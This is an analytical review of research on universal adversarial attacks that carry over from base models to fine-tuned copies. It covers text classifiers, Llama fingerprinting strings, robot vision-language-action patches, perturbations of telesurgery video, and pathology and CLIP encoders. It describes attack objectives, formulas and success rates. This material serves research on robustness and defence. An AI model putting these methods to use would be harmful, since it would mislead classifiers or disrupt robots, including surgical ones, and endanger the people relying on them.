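The six tasks were detecting fake reviews, fake news and hate speech, judging the sentiment of film reviews from two datasets (IMDB and SST), and sorting news into four topics. The other five tasks have two classes each. Xu and colleagues trained each classifier on 16 examples per class, or 64 for fake reviews and fake news, for a total of 32 to 128 texts. They used four prompt templates per task: two added only a gap, before or after the text, and two put a few words around the gap.

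The attack success rate here is the share of correctly classified texts that the classifier gets wrong once the attacker inserts at least one of three triggers. The table gives the results for five-token triggers, and the ± values show the spread over the four templates.

| Task | Random phrases | All-purpose triggers | Position-specific triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | 17.7% ± 13.9 | 49.4% ± 39.6 | 36.0% ± 21.2 |
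| Fake news | 12.8% ± 7.9 | 64.5% ± 30.8 | 61.8% ± 23.9 |
| Hate speech | 29.2% ± 16.9 | 44.3% ± 14.0 | 51.1% ± 17.4 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 8.1% ± 5.4 | 50.2% ± 31.7 | 43.7% ± 7.4 |
| Film reviews (SST) | 33.0% ± 21.0 | 57.8% ± 37.8 | 62.6% ± 21.6 |
| News topics | 5.6% ± 4.5 | 24.1% ± 26.9 | 43.9% ± 38.3 |

The position-specific triggers had an average success rate of 49.9%, the figure the paper highlights. The all-purpose ones averaged 48.4%, so knowing the position of the gap made little difference at this length. Knowing it helped more with three-token triggers, raising the average from 29.3% to 36.0%. Random phrases of either length had success rates between 4% and 33%, depending on the task.

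The comparison is fair because the random phrases also had three tries per text, but the 49.9% overstates how often a single trigger succeeds. If each trigger fooled the classifier on a different sixth of the texts, the three together would reach 50%, while each alone would reach only 17%. The paper does not report success rates for single triggers. An attacker who cannot see the classifier's answers would have to choose one trigger without knowing whether it worked.

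The results vary widely across templates. On news topics, the spread is almost as large as the average, so the same triggers must have worked far better with some templates than with others. Xu and colleagues found that templates with a few words around the gap were more robust than those with only a gap. Training on more examples also weakened the attack.

They also used the RoBERTa triggers against prompt-based classifiers made from BERT-large, an older model with a similar design. The five-token position-specific triggers averaged 41.3% on BERT-large and the three-token ones 38.7%, slightly more than on RoBERTa. The test did not include random phrases for comparison, so it is unclear how much of this effect would have come from inserting any words at all.

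### Conventional classifiers mostly resisted

For conventional classifiers, Xu and colleagues searched for new triggers that move the base model's summary vector as far as possible from its clean value, because the new output layer takes that vector as its input. The table compares the average success rates over the six tasks, using the position-specific triggers for the prompt-based classifiers.

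| Classifier | Random, 3 tokens | Searched, 3 tokens | Random, 5 tokens | Searched, 5 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-based | 12.4% | 36.0% | 17.7% | 49.9% |
| Conventional | 4.8% | 4.0% | 7.0% | 9.3% |

The three-token triggers did slightly worse than random phrases. Results for the five-token triggers ranged from 2.9% to 14.6% across the tasks, compared with 2.6% to 11.0% for random phrases. Both kinds of classifier averaged 83% to 84% accuracy on clean text, so a difference in accuracy cannot explain the gap.

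This result greatly narrows the paper's claim of a universal vulnerability. These particular triggers pose little risk to a company that fine-tunes RoBERTa with an ordinary output layer, even when the attacker has the exact base model.

### Does prompting keep the model closer to its old task?

Xu and colleagues' explanation is that a prompt-based classifier still fills a gap, as the base model learned to do, so a phrase that disrupts gap-filling in the base model should also disrupt it in the classifier. Conventional fine-tuning instead teaches the model to use its summary vector for a new purpose. Their plots of the output vectors fit this explanation. In prompt-based classifiers, the triggers clearly moved the vector at the gap. In conventional ones, fine-tuning moved the summary vector a long way, and the triggers hardly moved it.

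The effect of extra training examples fits too, since more training should take the model further from its starting point. (Backdoors planted during pre-training, a different attack, still worked with 128 examples per class.)

The results for different templates are harder to reconcile with this explanation. A natural sentence with a gap is closer to the pre-training task than a bare gap at the end of a text, yet classifiers that used natural sentences were more robust. Perhaps the words around the gap reduce the trigger's influence by indicating what kind of word belongs there. A bare gap lacks these words and is right beside the trigger.

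The failure on conventional classifiers could also come from the search. RoBERTa's pre-training has no task that uses the summary vector, so the attacker may learn little from the base model about which phrases will matter once a user trains that vector for classification. The choice of loss may also have weakened the attack. The search maximised the distance between vectors, which worked much worse in Hu and colleagues' few-shot experiments than changing their direction.

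Prompt-based classifiers were also more fragile in general, since random five-token phrases fooled them two and a half times as often as conventional classifiers. Testing the gap-filling triggers on conventional classifiers would have helped to separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't report doing so. It also doesn't make clear whether both kinds of classifier had the same number of training examples.

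Fixed phrases can lower accuracy far more when the attacker searches for them directly on a sentiment classifier. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports phrases that cut accuracy on SST to 4% for positive texts and 12% for negative ones.

### LinkPrompt: more natural triggers

The 2022 triggers are easy to spot because their words do not belong together. Xu and Wang (2024), in *LinkPrompt*, added a second term to the loss that rewards triggers whose tokens follow naturally from one another:

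L = L_adv + α L_sem, where L_sem = −(1/(n−1)) Σ p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

L_adv is the original loss, n is the number of tokens in the trigger, and the sum runs from the second token to the last. A larger α makes the trigger more fluent but usually weakens the attack. Setting α to zero gives the 2022 method.

On the same six tasks and base model, the best value of α for each task gave a success rate above 70%, and close to 100% on news topics and both sets of film reviews. An attacker who knows nothing about the task could not choose α this way. Xu and Wang's formula measures success for a single trigger, but the rates near 100% on two-class tasks suggest that they too counted the best of several. On such tasks, a phrase that always pushes towards the same label can succeed only about half the time, the same limit as for the linear classifier's fixed pattern.

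ChatGPT compared texts containing the two kinds of trigger and rated the LinkPrompt version more natural in 52% to 93% of cases, depending on the task and trigger length. Xu and Wang acknowledge that human evaluators still found the triggers unnatural.

The fluency term had mixed effects on transfer to BERT-large. With three tokens, the 2022 method averaged 60.8%, and no value of α above zero exceeded 43.9%. With five or seven tokens, every value of α tested improved the average. The 60.8% is far above the 30% to 39% that Xu and colleagues reported for three-token triggers on BERT-large, which shows how much results can vary between triggers and templates.

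LinkPrompt's triggers also worked better than random phrases against Llama 2 classifiers fine-tuned with LoRA. But Xu and Wang had computed them on RoBERTa, so this tested transfer between unrelated models.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Direct follow-ups are rare. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, October 2026) names only two studies of triggers that transfer across tasks, one of which is the 2022 paper. The closest recent evidence on fine-tuned copies comes from fingerprinting, which tests whether a company has secretly built its product on someone else's model. The base model's owner computes strings that make it give a preset wrong answer to simple questions, then checks whether the suspect model gives the same wrong answers.

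*ProFLingo* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is an early version that used 50 questions. Strings computed on Llama-2-7b produced the chosen answer on 18% to 58% of questions in eight popular fine-tuned copies, and on at most 4% in unrelated models. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned a copy themselves with a form of LoRA, the rate fell from 96% to 62% after 800 training examples, then more slowly, to a low of 24% during a run of 240,000 examples.

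Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SRAF*, found a much steeper drop in success when they computed strings on Llama-2-7B alone. The strings worked on 78% of questions put to the base model, but on 0% to 30% of those put to six copies trained further on example answers (supervised fine-tuning).

| Model under attack | Strings from the base model alone | Strings from the base and a pruned version, with two chat templates |
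|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B (base) | 78% | 98% |
| Finance copy | 2% | 16% |
| Vicuna (chat) | 14% | 56% |
| WizardMath | 30% | 58% |
| Chinese-language copy | 8% | 60% |
| Code Llama | 0% | 12% |
| Llemma (mathematics) | 2% | 4% |

The zero for Code Llama is unsurprising, because its makers trained it on more than 500 billion further tokens. The WizardMath result is more informative, because the strings lost more than half of their effect even though the model's weights are almost identical to the base model's by the similarity measure that Wang and colleagues use. Copies tuned on human preferences kept much more of the effect, at 34% to 84%.

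The last column shows that an attacker can recover part of the loss with public material. A chat template is the fixed text that a service puts around the user's message. Adding templates to the computation raised the rate on Vicuna from 14% to an average of 34%, even without a second model. So the loss comes partly from changes in the surrounding text, not only from changes in the weights.

These strings are computed in advance on the base model, but each is made for a single question, so they are not universal. They also have to produce one particular wrong answer, so the share of questions answered wrongly in any way could be higher.

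In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) tested universal sentences that they found by querying DeepSeek V3. They appended the sentences to mathematics problems given to R1, a reasoning model from the same lineage. R1 made an error with at least one of three sentences on 4.5% of problems, compared with a normal error rate of 1.5%. If the 1.5% is for a single run, three independent runs with no attack would produce at least one error on up to 4.4% of problems, so the combined figure is weak evidence of an effect. Individually, the most effective sentence doubled the error rate and another left it unchanged.

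Several other recent tests used target models that were not fine-tuned copies of the source model. Soor, Ghosh and Sur (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation*, computed a four-token suffix on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct. It lowered paraphrase-detection accuracy by 28 points on that model, 45 on Phi-1.5 and 41 on TinyLlama. With four worked examples in the prompt, the suffix did not lower Phi-1.5's accuracy on this task, but it still lowered TinyLlama's by 39 points. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) measures reply language instead of accuracy. Suffixes that made one model answer in German also worked on other models of the same family, on 5% to 95% of prompts.

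Liu and colleagues' experiments isolate the effect of changing the task while the weights stay the same. They attacked Jev, a commercial model that answers whatever multiple-choice or yes/no question a developer writes, and found their suffixes by querying Jev rather than a base model. A suffix found on ten documents changed an average of 43% of correct, confident answers on new documents from the same dataset, but only 18% on other datasets with different questions. One suffix was an exception, changing 90% to 100% of answers on five other datasets. For most suffixes, a new task and new documents removed more than half of the effect without any fine-tuning.

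## Robot policies: one patch or pattern for a whole run

A camera-guided robot takes many images during a task, and an attacker must disturb most of them to make it fail. The attacker can use one universal perturbation for the whole run. Several studies since late 2025 have computed a visible patch on a public robot model and tested it on fine-tuned copies in a simulator. The patch made ordinary copies fail almost every task, but copies made with a newer fine-tuning recipe still completed 40% to 62% of their tasks.

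### From camera images to movements

A vision-language-action model controls a robot from a picture and a written instruction. OpenVLA-7B, the base model in most of these experiments, works in four stages:

1. A vision encoder turns the picture into features, one vector for each small region.
2. A projector converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words.
3. The language model processes the converted picture and the instruction together.
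4. An action head turns the result into seven numbers that tell the robot arm how to move.

The robot moves, takes a new picture and repeats the process. A wrong movement changes what the robot sees next, so small errors can build up over a run. A per-input attack has to finish before the robot needs its next command, but a patch that the attacker prints in advance and leaves on the table stays in view with no further work.

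The main fine-tuned targets are OpenVLA-OFT models, made with a recipe from *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). OpenVLA generates each command piece by piece, as a language model generates words. With the OFT recipe, the model predicts several future commands at once, as continuous numbers, and can use more than one camera. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) follows the official settings and fine-tunes OpenVLA-7B with LoRA, so the original weights probably remain fixed in these fine-tuned models too.

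### How UPA-RFAS computes the patch

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, presented an attack called UPA-RFAS. It optimises a single patch of 50 by 50 pixels, about 5% of a 224 by 224 picture. During the computation, the program pastes the patch at random positions and angles, so that it does not depend on one viewpoint. The objective has four terms:

maximise L₁ + λ₁ L_con + λ₂ L_PAD + λ₃ L_PSM

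The first two terms push the image features after the projector away from their clean values. L₁ sums the absolute changes, and L_con is a contrastive term like AdvEncoder's.

L_PAD is computed from attention weights, which determine how much each word of the instruction draws on each region of the picture. It compares these weights with and without the patch for the 30% of word tokens that attend most to the picture. It rewards increases in attention to the patch and penalises increases elsewhere.

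L_PSM breaks the match between image and instruction by moving the patch's features towards those of common robot phrases, such as "pick up" or "left", and away from those of the instruction the robot received.

While computing the patch, Lu and colleagues also add a faint perturbation to each batch of pictures, at most 2/255 per pixel, chosen to weaken the patch's effect. They then improve the patch with this perturbation in place. The aim is to imitate a more robust model without having to train one, because earlier work on image classifiers found that perturbations computed on slightly robust models transfer better.

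The two feature terms contribute most to the attack's strength. On four OpenVLA-OFT copies, the full attack left a task success rate of 61.50%, where lower means a stronger attack. Without both feature terms, the rate was 85.75%. Removing the attention term, the instruction term or the faint perturbation raised it by only 0.75 to 2 points, which is within the chance variation of 400 runs. L_con mattered more than L₁, as removing L_con alone raised the rate to 70.75%, while removing L₁ alone raised it to 64.00%. Like Hu and colleagues' few-shot results, this suggests that the direction of a feature change matters more than its size.

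### When a shift in one model forces a shift in the other

Lu and colleagues support the attack with a mathematical argument. Write s(x) for the features that the surrogate model gives to picture x, and t(x) for the target's features. The argument assumes that a matrix A nearly converts one into the other:

t(x) = s(x)A + e(x)

Here e(x) is the part the conversion misses. The assumption also requires that adding the patch changes e by at most ε_E, which is unrelated to the perturbation budget ε.

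Let Δs and Δt be the changes that the patch causes in the two models' features. Subtracting the equation for the clean picture from the one for the patched picture gives Δt = Δs A + Δe. A matrix shrinks a vector at most by a factor of its smallest singular value, σ_min(A), and the error can cancel at most ε_E of what remains. Therefore

‖Δt‖ ≥ σ_min(A) ‖Δs‖ − ε_E

If σ_min(A) is 0.5 and ε_E is 2, a shift of length 10 in the surrogate implies a shift of at least 3 in the target.

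The result is correct but may guarantee very little, because it depends on the direction that A shrinks most. Suppose A doubles one feature and multiplies another by 0.1. A shift of 10 in the first feature becomes 20, but σ_min(A) is 0.1, so with ε_E still at 2, the bound is 0.1 × 10 − 2 = −1, which guarantees nothing.

The paper's measurements do not show whether the bound is useful. A linear map from surrogate features to target features explained about 65% of the variance in the target's features (R² of about 0.654), and the best-matched directions in the two feature spaces had correlations close to 1. The first figure measures average agreement and the second measures the best agreement, but the bound depends on the worst direction. Lu and colleagues describe the shared part as a low-dimensional subspace, which suggests that σ_min(A) could be close to zero outside it. They do not report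 σ_min(A) or ε_E.

The measurements make it plausible that a patch will transfer if it shifts features within the shared subspace. Even then, the bound covers only features, and a robot can sometimes complete its task despite a large change in them.

### Task success with and without the patch

The tests use LIBERO, a simulator benchmark with four suites of ten tasks. The Spatial suite varies the layout, Object varies the objects, Goal varies the goal, and Long contains tasks with several steps. Lu and colleagues ran each task ten times, for 100 runs per suite.

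The paper computes patches on two surrogate models. The first is the base model, OpenVLA-7B, with pictures of real robots from the BridgeData V2 dataset. The second is a copy of OpenVLA already fine-tuned on LIBERO-Long, with simulated pictures. The paper labels the two settings "physical" and "simulated", but the scores for both come from the simulator. Only the first setting tests transfer from a base model to its fine-tuned copies.

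The earlier patches are six versions of attacks from *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025). These attacks target the model's predicted movements instead of its features. The table gives the task success rate, with the most harmful earlier patch in each row. The last two rows are averages over the four suites.

| Target | No patch | UPA-RFAS, from base model | Earlier patch, from base model | UPA-RFAS, from LIBERO-Long copy | Earlier patch, from LIBERO-Long copy |
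|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFT copy for Spatial | 98% | 69% | 92% | 66% | 79% |
| OFT copy for Object | 98% | 74% | 81% | 43% | 86% |
| OFT copy for Goal | 98% | 76% | 61% | 62% | 57% |
| OFT copy for Long | 94% | 27% | 80% | 3% | 3% |
| OFT copy for all suites | 98.25% | 40.25% | 65.00% | 5.75% | 41.25% |
| π0 (unrelated model) | 92.00% | 83.50% | 89.00% | 86.00% | 88.50% |

The four separate copies averaged 97.00% without a patch and 61.50% with the patch computed on the base model. UPA-RFAS was the strongest attack on average, although one of the earlier patches did better on Goal in both settings.

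UPA-RFAS did more damage to every OFT target when Lu and colleagues computed it on the LIBERO-Long copy than when they computed it on the base model. Zhang, Song and colleagues found the opposite for handwritten digits. The likely reason is that the LIBERO-Long copy had trained on the same simulated world as the targets. The OFT target for Long had even trained on the same tasks as the LIBERO-Long copy. Four of the six earlier patches left this target with a success rate of 3% or 4%, and the other two left it with 25% and 62%.

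The change from real to simulated pictures is a better explanation for the weaker results in the "physical" setting than the smoothing of movements on a real robot. Lu and colleagues give smoothing as part of the reason, but no real robot was involved in these results.

The transfer tests have no random-patch control, but two other studies suggest how much a random patch alone would lower success. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, put random patches of the same size in both camera views of OpenVLA-OFT, and average success fell from 97.2% to 85.7%. A 2026 study with one random patch under an object found 87.5% success. So about ten points of the 35-point fall on the separate copies could come from any patch, and the earlier patches from the base model, which left averages of 84.5% to 90.25%, may have worked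 no better than random ones. On π0, Xu and colleagues' random patches lowered success by about five points, which could explain more than half of the small effect there.

Patch size also has a large effect. On the four separate copies, a patch computed on the base model and covering 3% of the picture left a success rate of 79.75%, and one covering 10% left 20.75%.

### Ordinary copies fail almost completely

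Copies of OpenVLA that keep its original way of producing commands are much easier to attack than OFT copies. An appendix to the UPA-RFAS paper reports OpenVLA's success rate on LIBERO as 76.5% without a patch, 71.7% with random noise and 2.75% with the patch from the base model. For this patch, the test appears to be another test of transfer from the base model, because the success rates without a patch are those of LIBERO-tuned copies. The paper, however, calls it a white-box test, in which the attacker has the target's own weights.

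Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Hijack*, found the same with a different attack. They argue that a model must find the robot's arm in the picture before planning a movement. Their patch therefore weakens the features of the real arm and makes the encoder respond to the patch as if it were an arm. They computed it on OpenVLA-7B with real pictures and tested it in LIBERO, with 500 runs per copy.

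| Task failure rate, averaged over four copies | OpenVLA | UniVLA | CronusVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 25.6% | 5.1% | 8.3% |
| Random noise | 31.9% | 6.9% | 9.6% |
| Picture of a robot arm | 50.1% | 10.3% | 10.0% |
| VLA-Hijack | 99.8% | 73.5% | 17.8% |

UniVLA and CronusVLA produce their commands differently from OpenVLA. The results on UniVLA ranged from 17.8% on Goal to 100% on Object, so the average doesn't show that the attack mostly failed against the Goal copy.

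The two papers disagree sharply about the earlier attacks. Fu and colleagues report that copies of OpenVLA still complete about 64% of tasks under one version, which was computed on real pictures. Lu and colleagues report 0% for what seems to be the same version. Differences in where the patch sits in the picture may explain the gap.

### Why OFT copies resist more

A second camera is one possible reason. OpenVLA uses only a fixed view of the scene, while the standard OFT model also uses a camera on the robot's wrist. Xu and colleagues computed patches directly on each target's own encoders, which should be easier than transferring them, and applied a separate patch to each camera. OpenVLA failed every task, but OpenVLA-OFT completed 35% of them and π0 completed 54%. Xu and colleagues suggest that extra views provide information that the patch does not corrupt, and that training on wrist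 views from the start helps π0 further.

The OFT copy for all suites, which Lu and colleagues call "OpenVLA-oft-w", gives indirect support. It was much more vulnerable than the four separate copies. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) uses almost the same name for a version trained on all four suites without the wrist camera. If these are the same model, it had no clean second view. But its training data also differed from that of the other copies, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the camera.

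### Going back one more generation

OpenVLA was fine-tuned from Prismatic-7B, a public model that answers questions about images but does not control robots. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (Pang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) computes patches using only Prismatic-7B. The patches disturb the image features after the projector, then suppress traces of the objects and relations named in the instruction.

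On OpenVLA models fine-tuned on LIBERO, the patch lowered average success from 69% to 33%. A patch of random noise lowered it to 49% and a plain grey square to 48%, so more than half of the drop occurs even with a patch that wasn't optimized. On UniVLA, which also descends from Prismatic-7B, the patch lowered success from 93% to 46%, while random noise lowered it to 68%. Patches computed on real images worked about as well as those computed on simulated ones.

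Pang and colleagues also tried computing the attack on other source models and using it against OpenVLA. The attack from LLaVA-1.5, which shares OpenVLA's language model but has a different vision encoder, left OpenVLA's success rate at 44%. The attack from PaliGemma, which shares neither, left it at 49% and was no more effective than noise. Much of the inherited weakness therefore seems to come from the vision encoder.

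A patch computed on a base model does not always work against models derived from it. Patches computed on PaliGemma hardly affected π0.5, a robot model derived from it, whose success rate was 93.6% with the patch and 94.6% with random noise. Pang and colleagues give two reasons. Training changed much of PaliGemma, and π0.5 refines its movements over many steps, which may smooth out disturbances. Their experiments do not separate the two effects.

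Results on the older π0, which generates movements in a similar way, cast doubt on the smoothing explanation. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) computed patches on FastWAM, a robot model unrelated to OpenVLA, and lowered π0's success rate from 93% to 24%. A random patch in the same place lowered it only to 76%.

Placement explains part of that strength. Liu and colleagues put a 25-centimetre patch under an object the robot had to handle. The same patch elsewhere on the table left π0 with 50% to 77% success, depending on the spot. When they recomputed UPA-RFAS on FastWAM and put it under the object, it left π0 at 49% and OpenVLA-OFT at 66%. The OFT result is close to the 61.5% that Lu and colleagues got using the true base model as the source. Good placement and simulated training images may therefore compensate for an unrelated source model, although the two set-ups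 differ too much for a direct comparison.

Liu and colleagues could also choose which step would fail. In tasks with two objects, they moved the patch to a spot under the second object. The success rate fell to about 3%, and in nearly nine out of ten failed runs the robot had already handled the first object correctly.

### Tests on real robots

The evidence from real robots is thin. Lu and colleagues tried their patch three times on each of three tasks (grasping, placing and manipulating objects) and report that the robot failed every time, wherever they put the patch. They describe the test as qualitative and report no control with a random patch. Liu and colleagues also printed their two patches and report that both disrupted a real robot.

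### A fixed pattern in a surgical video stream

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies*, ran far more physical tests, 620 in all, but did not study transfer from a base model. Their attacker alters the video sent over the network during remote surgery and has the weights of the trained policy, the model that chooses the robot's movements. The main experiments therefore test whether one faint pattern keeps working as the picture changes.

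The researchers trained three policies for a da Vinci research robot, using 80 human demonstrations of debridement and 100 of suturing. In debridement, the robot moved a piece of foam that stood in for dead tissue, and in suturing it pushed a needle through artificial tissue. These policies are not in clinical use.

They compared three ways of computing the perturbation:

- The fixed pattern comes from the training pictures and the policy's weights. The attacker adds the same pattern to every frame.
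- The per-frame attack uses the weights and the current picture to run a new optimisation for each frame.
- The trained generator learns from the training pictures and weights in advance, then produces a new perturbation for each frame in one pass. It imitates changes in brightness, contrast or gamma.

In the disruptive version, each method maximises ‖a′ − a‖², the squared difference between the movements with and without the perturbation. The table shows how many of ten runs succeeded.

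| Attack | Debridement: ACT | Debridement: Diffusion Policy | Debridement: π0 | Suturing: ACT | Suturing: Diffusion Policy | Suturing: π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Random noise | 9 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Fixed pattern | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Per-frame attack | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained generator | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Across all six combinations, the fixed pattern lowered the number of successful runs from 43 to 17 out of 60, while random noise lowered it to 40. One pattern can therefore disrupt a whole run, but less reliably than a perturbation that changes with the image. Ten runs per combination are too few to rank the policies. The generator also had an advantage because its changes had no fixed budget and altered the image more.

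The fixed pattern took 0.1 milliseconds to apply to a frame, and the generator took 4 to 18 milliseconds. The per-frame attack took about a tenth of a second on ACT and three to five seconds on the other two policies. That delay visibly slowed the video. In an informal test, nine students watched recordings of debridement and pressed a key when something looked wrong. They noticed the per-frame attack after an average of 1.8 seconds, the generator after 5.2 and the fixed pattern after 6.3. By then, the fixed pattern had moved the instrument about 12 millimetres off course and the generator about 43.

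Steering the robot in a chosen direction was harder, as were targeted attacks that used one shared perturbation against image encoders. The fixed pattern still caused many failures, but it changed the target joint's movement in the intended direction by at most 0.7%, averaged over a run. The generator reached 4.6% in its best case.

The fixed pattern also transferred poorly. Jin and colleagues computed one pattern on ACT and used it against π0 on suturing, then computed another from debridement pictures and used it on suturing. Neither had much effect. ACT is not π0's base model, so the first test is only weak evidence about transfer to fine-tuned copies. The generator did transfer from ACT to π0 in attacks meant only to cause disruption.

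## Attacking with the wrong base model: pathology and image-text models

An attacker who guesses the wrong base model can exploit only the weaknesses it shares with the right one. Encoders for tissue images share many weaknesses. A perturbation computed on one public encoder left classifiers built on three others with about 25% to 49% accuracy, compared with 12% when the encoders matched. Models that match images with text usually shared fewer weaknesses. One attack computed on such a model fooled many unrelated classifiers, but it needed a larger perturbation and a list of the classifiers' labels.

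### Classifiers built on pathology encoders

A pathology foundation model is an encoder trained on a very large number of images of stained tissue. In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested universal perturbations on classifiers built from seven such encoders. They published a fuller version in June 2026, *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, with more datasets and other kinds of model.

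All seven encoders are vision transformers, but they differ in size and training data. Some are related, since two come from the company Paige and three from Bioptimus.

To build a classifier, the researchers froze an encoder and trained a logistic regression on its features. If f(x) is the feature vector for image x, the probability of tissue class k is

p(k | x) = exp(wₖ·f(x) + bₖ) / Σₘ exp(wₘ·f(x) + bₘ)

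and training sets only the weights w and b. The training data were 100,000 small images of colorectal cancer and normal tissue in nine classes, such as fat, muscle and tumour. The test data were 7,180 images from 50 other patients. The experiments do not cover full fine-tuning.

### Matching and mismatched encoders

The attack adjusts δ to minimise the average cosine similarity between f(x) and f(x + δ), a loss much like the basic one that Huang and colleagues used on CLIP. Two additions are meant to improve transfer. The encoders divide each picture into 256 squares, and each step applies δ to a random 130 of them. The program also leaves out the part of the gradient that passes through attention, the mechanism that relates squares to one another, because attention works differently in each encoder. When Wang and colleagues removed both additions, the perturbation became stronger on the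 encoder used to compute it and weaker on the others.

The budget was ε = 20 on the 0–255 scale, twice AdvEncoder's. The table shows results for a perturbation computed on the encoder UNI2-h.

| Encoder under attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h (match) | 97.37% | 12.27% | 85.10 |
| Virchow2 | 97.23% | 25.52% | 71.71 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 96.42% | 48.69% | 47.73 |

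Accuracy on Virchow, the predecessor of Virchow2, fell to 24.5%. Random guessing among nine equally common classes would score 11%, so the matching attack leaves the classifier with almost no useful information. The Prov-GigaPath classifier still gets about half the images right. Wang and colleagues repeated the test for all 49 combinations of source and target encoder and report a high degree of transfer in every one.

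Random noise within the same limits had a negligible effect. The noise was somewhat weaker than the perturbation, because its values were spread evenly between −20 and +20, while many of the perturbation's values were at one of those limits. But the noise's typical size was still more than half the maximum, so strength alone is unlikely to explain the difference in effect.

The set-up favours the attacker because the 900 images used to compute the perturbation came from the classifiers' own training set, with 100 from each class. But the same perturbation also worked on tissue from a separate collection, where it lowered accuracy on six tumour types by 16.1 to 51.6 points, depending on the encoder.

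The other choice is the step size. Wang and colleagues scaled it so that a pixel can move up to θ times the budget over the whole computation, and they varied θ. On UNI2-h, the perturbation kept getting stronger as θ grew. On the other encoders, it was strongest at θ = 10 and then weakened. Wang and colleagues used θ = 10 in the main tests, but an attacker who could measure success only on UNI2-h would have chosen a larger value. Similarly, Ban and Dong's best attack on the base model was not the best on its fine-tuned copies.

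### Why these encoders share a weakness

Wang and colleagues offer two reasons why the perturbation transfers. It has a visible grid that lines up with the squares into which the encoders divide an image. It also contains dark spots that resemble cell nuclei, and every pathology model has to be sensitive to nuclei because their shape and density matter for diagnosis.

The grid cannot be the whole explanation, because the perturbation also worked on two convolutional networks, which do not divide pictures into squares. On a set of lung and colon images, accuracy fell from 92.75% to 46.89% on KimiaNet and from 83.14% to 20.01% on CSCO. The set has five equally common classes, so CSCO did no better than a model that gives every image the same answer. But the random-noise results cover only the seven transformers, so these two networks may simply be more sensitive to any disturbance. The nuclei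 explanation is plausible but untested. Testing a perturbation with the spots removed, or one made only of spots, would help settle it.

Transfer to CONCH, a pathology model trained on images with captions, was much weaker. Accuracy with a trained output layer fell from 95.6% to 78.9%. When CONCH instead classified each image by the class description that best matched it, accuracy fell from 79.1% to 69.8%.

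Even computing the perturbation on the right encoder does not guarantee a large effect. SlideChat answers questions about whole slides and uses CONCH to encode them. A perturbation computed on CONCH lowered SlideChat's overall accuracy only from 54.2% to 49.1%, although accuracy fell by 18.7 points on one task, predicting whether a tumour has oestrogen receptors.

### What a pool of models gains and costs

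An attacker who is unsure of the base model can compute one perturbation on several candidates. Wang and colleagues used a fixed-size pool of encoders and switched the source encoder at random every eight steps. The perturbation did more damage to encoders in the pool than to those outside it. Larger pools made the effect on outside encoders broader and more even but weakened it on each encoder in the pool.

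Linear classifiers with 100 weights of +0.1 or −0.1 show how this trade-off can arise. Suppose four of them, A to D, take their signs from a common pattern, but each reverses a different 20. With ε = 0.05, a perturbation computed on A lowers A's score by 0.5. A and D disagree on 40 signs, so the same perturbation lowers D's score by only (60 − 40) × 0.005 = 0.1. If the attacker instead follows the majority of A, B and C at every pixel, the perturbation matches the common pattern and lowers all four scores by (80 − 20) × 0.005 = 0.3. Pooling the three models therefore weakens the attack on A by 0.2 and strengthens it by the same amount on D, which was not in the pool.

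Wang and colleagues similarly attribute the weaker effect on known encoders to conflicting gradients. The limited number of steps may also contribute. They used the same schedule of steps for every pool, and if that means the usual 1,800 steps, each member of a pool of six would get only about 300. Running more steps might restore some of the effect.

### ETU: from one image-text model to others

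Image-text models such as CLIP have one encoder for pictures and another for text, and give a picture and its matching caption similar features. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Vision-Language Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Huang and Bai, 2024) presented ETU, an early attempt to compute a universal perturbation that works across such models. The perturbation moves a picture's features away from both their original values and the caption's features. To avoid fitting the source model too closely, ETU also enlarges random pieces of the perturbation to full size and applies them to mixtures of pictures.

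The main test was caption retrieval, in which the model ranks captions for a picture. The table shows the attack success rate for the top-ranked caption, which is how often the perturbed picture deceives the model. Zhang and colleagues computed the perturbation on CLIP with a ViT-B/16 image encoder, at ε = 12/255. They computed and tested it on the same Flickr30K pictures, so only the MSCOCO column shows its effect on new pictures.

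| Model under attack | Flickr30K | MSCOCO |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 (match) | 88.5% | 93.6% |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 56.8% | 78.6% |
| CLIP, ResNet-101 | 52.5% | 72.0% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 22.6% | 45.1% |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 20.9% | 43.5% |
| TCL | 18.6% | 34.0% |
| ALBEF | 13.1% | 32.4% |

TCL and ALBEF are image-text models with different training objectives from CLIP's. Their image encoders have the same ViT-B/16 architecture as the source, but the perturbation worked far better on CLIP's ResNets than on either of these models, so a similar architecture was not enough for good transfer. Transfer also depended on direction. With MSCOCO, a perturbation computed on the ViT-B/16 had a success rate of 78.6% on CLIP's ResNet-50, but one computed on the ResNet-50 had a success rate of only 25.8% on the ViT-B/16.

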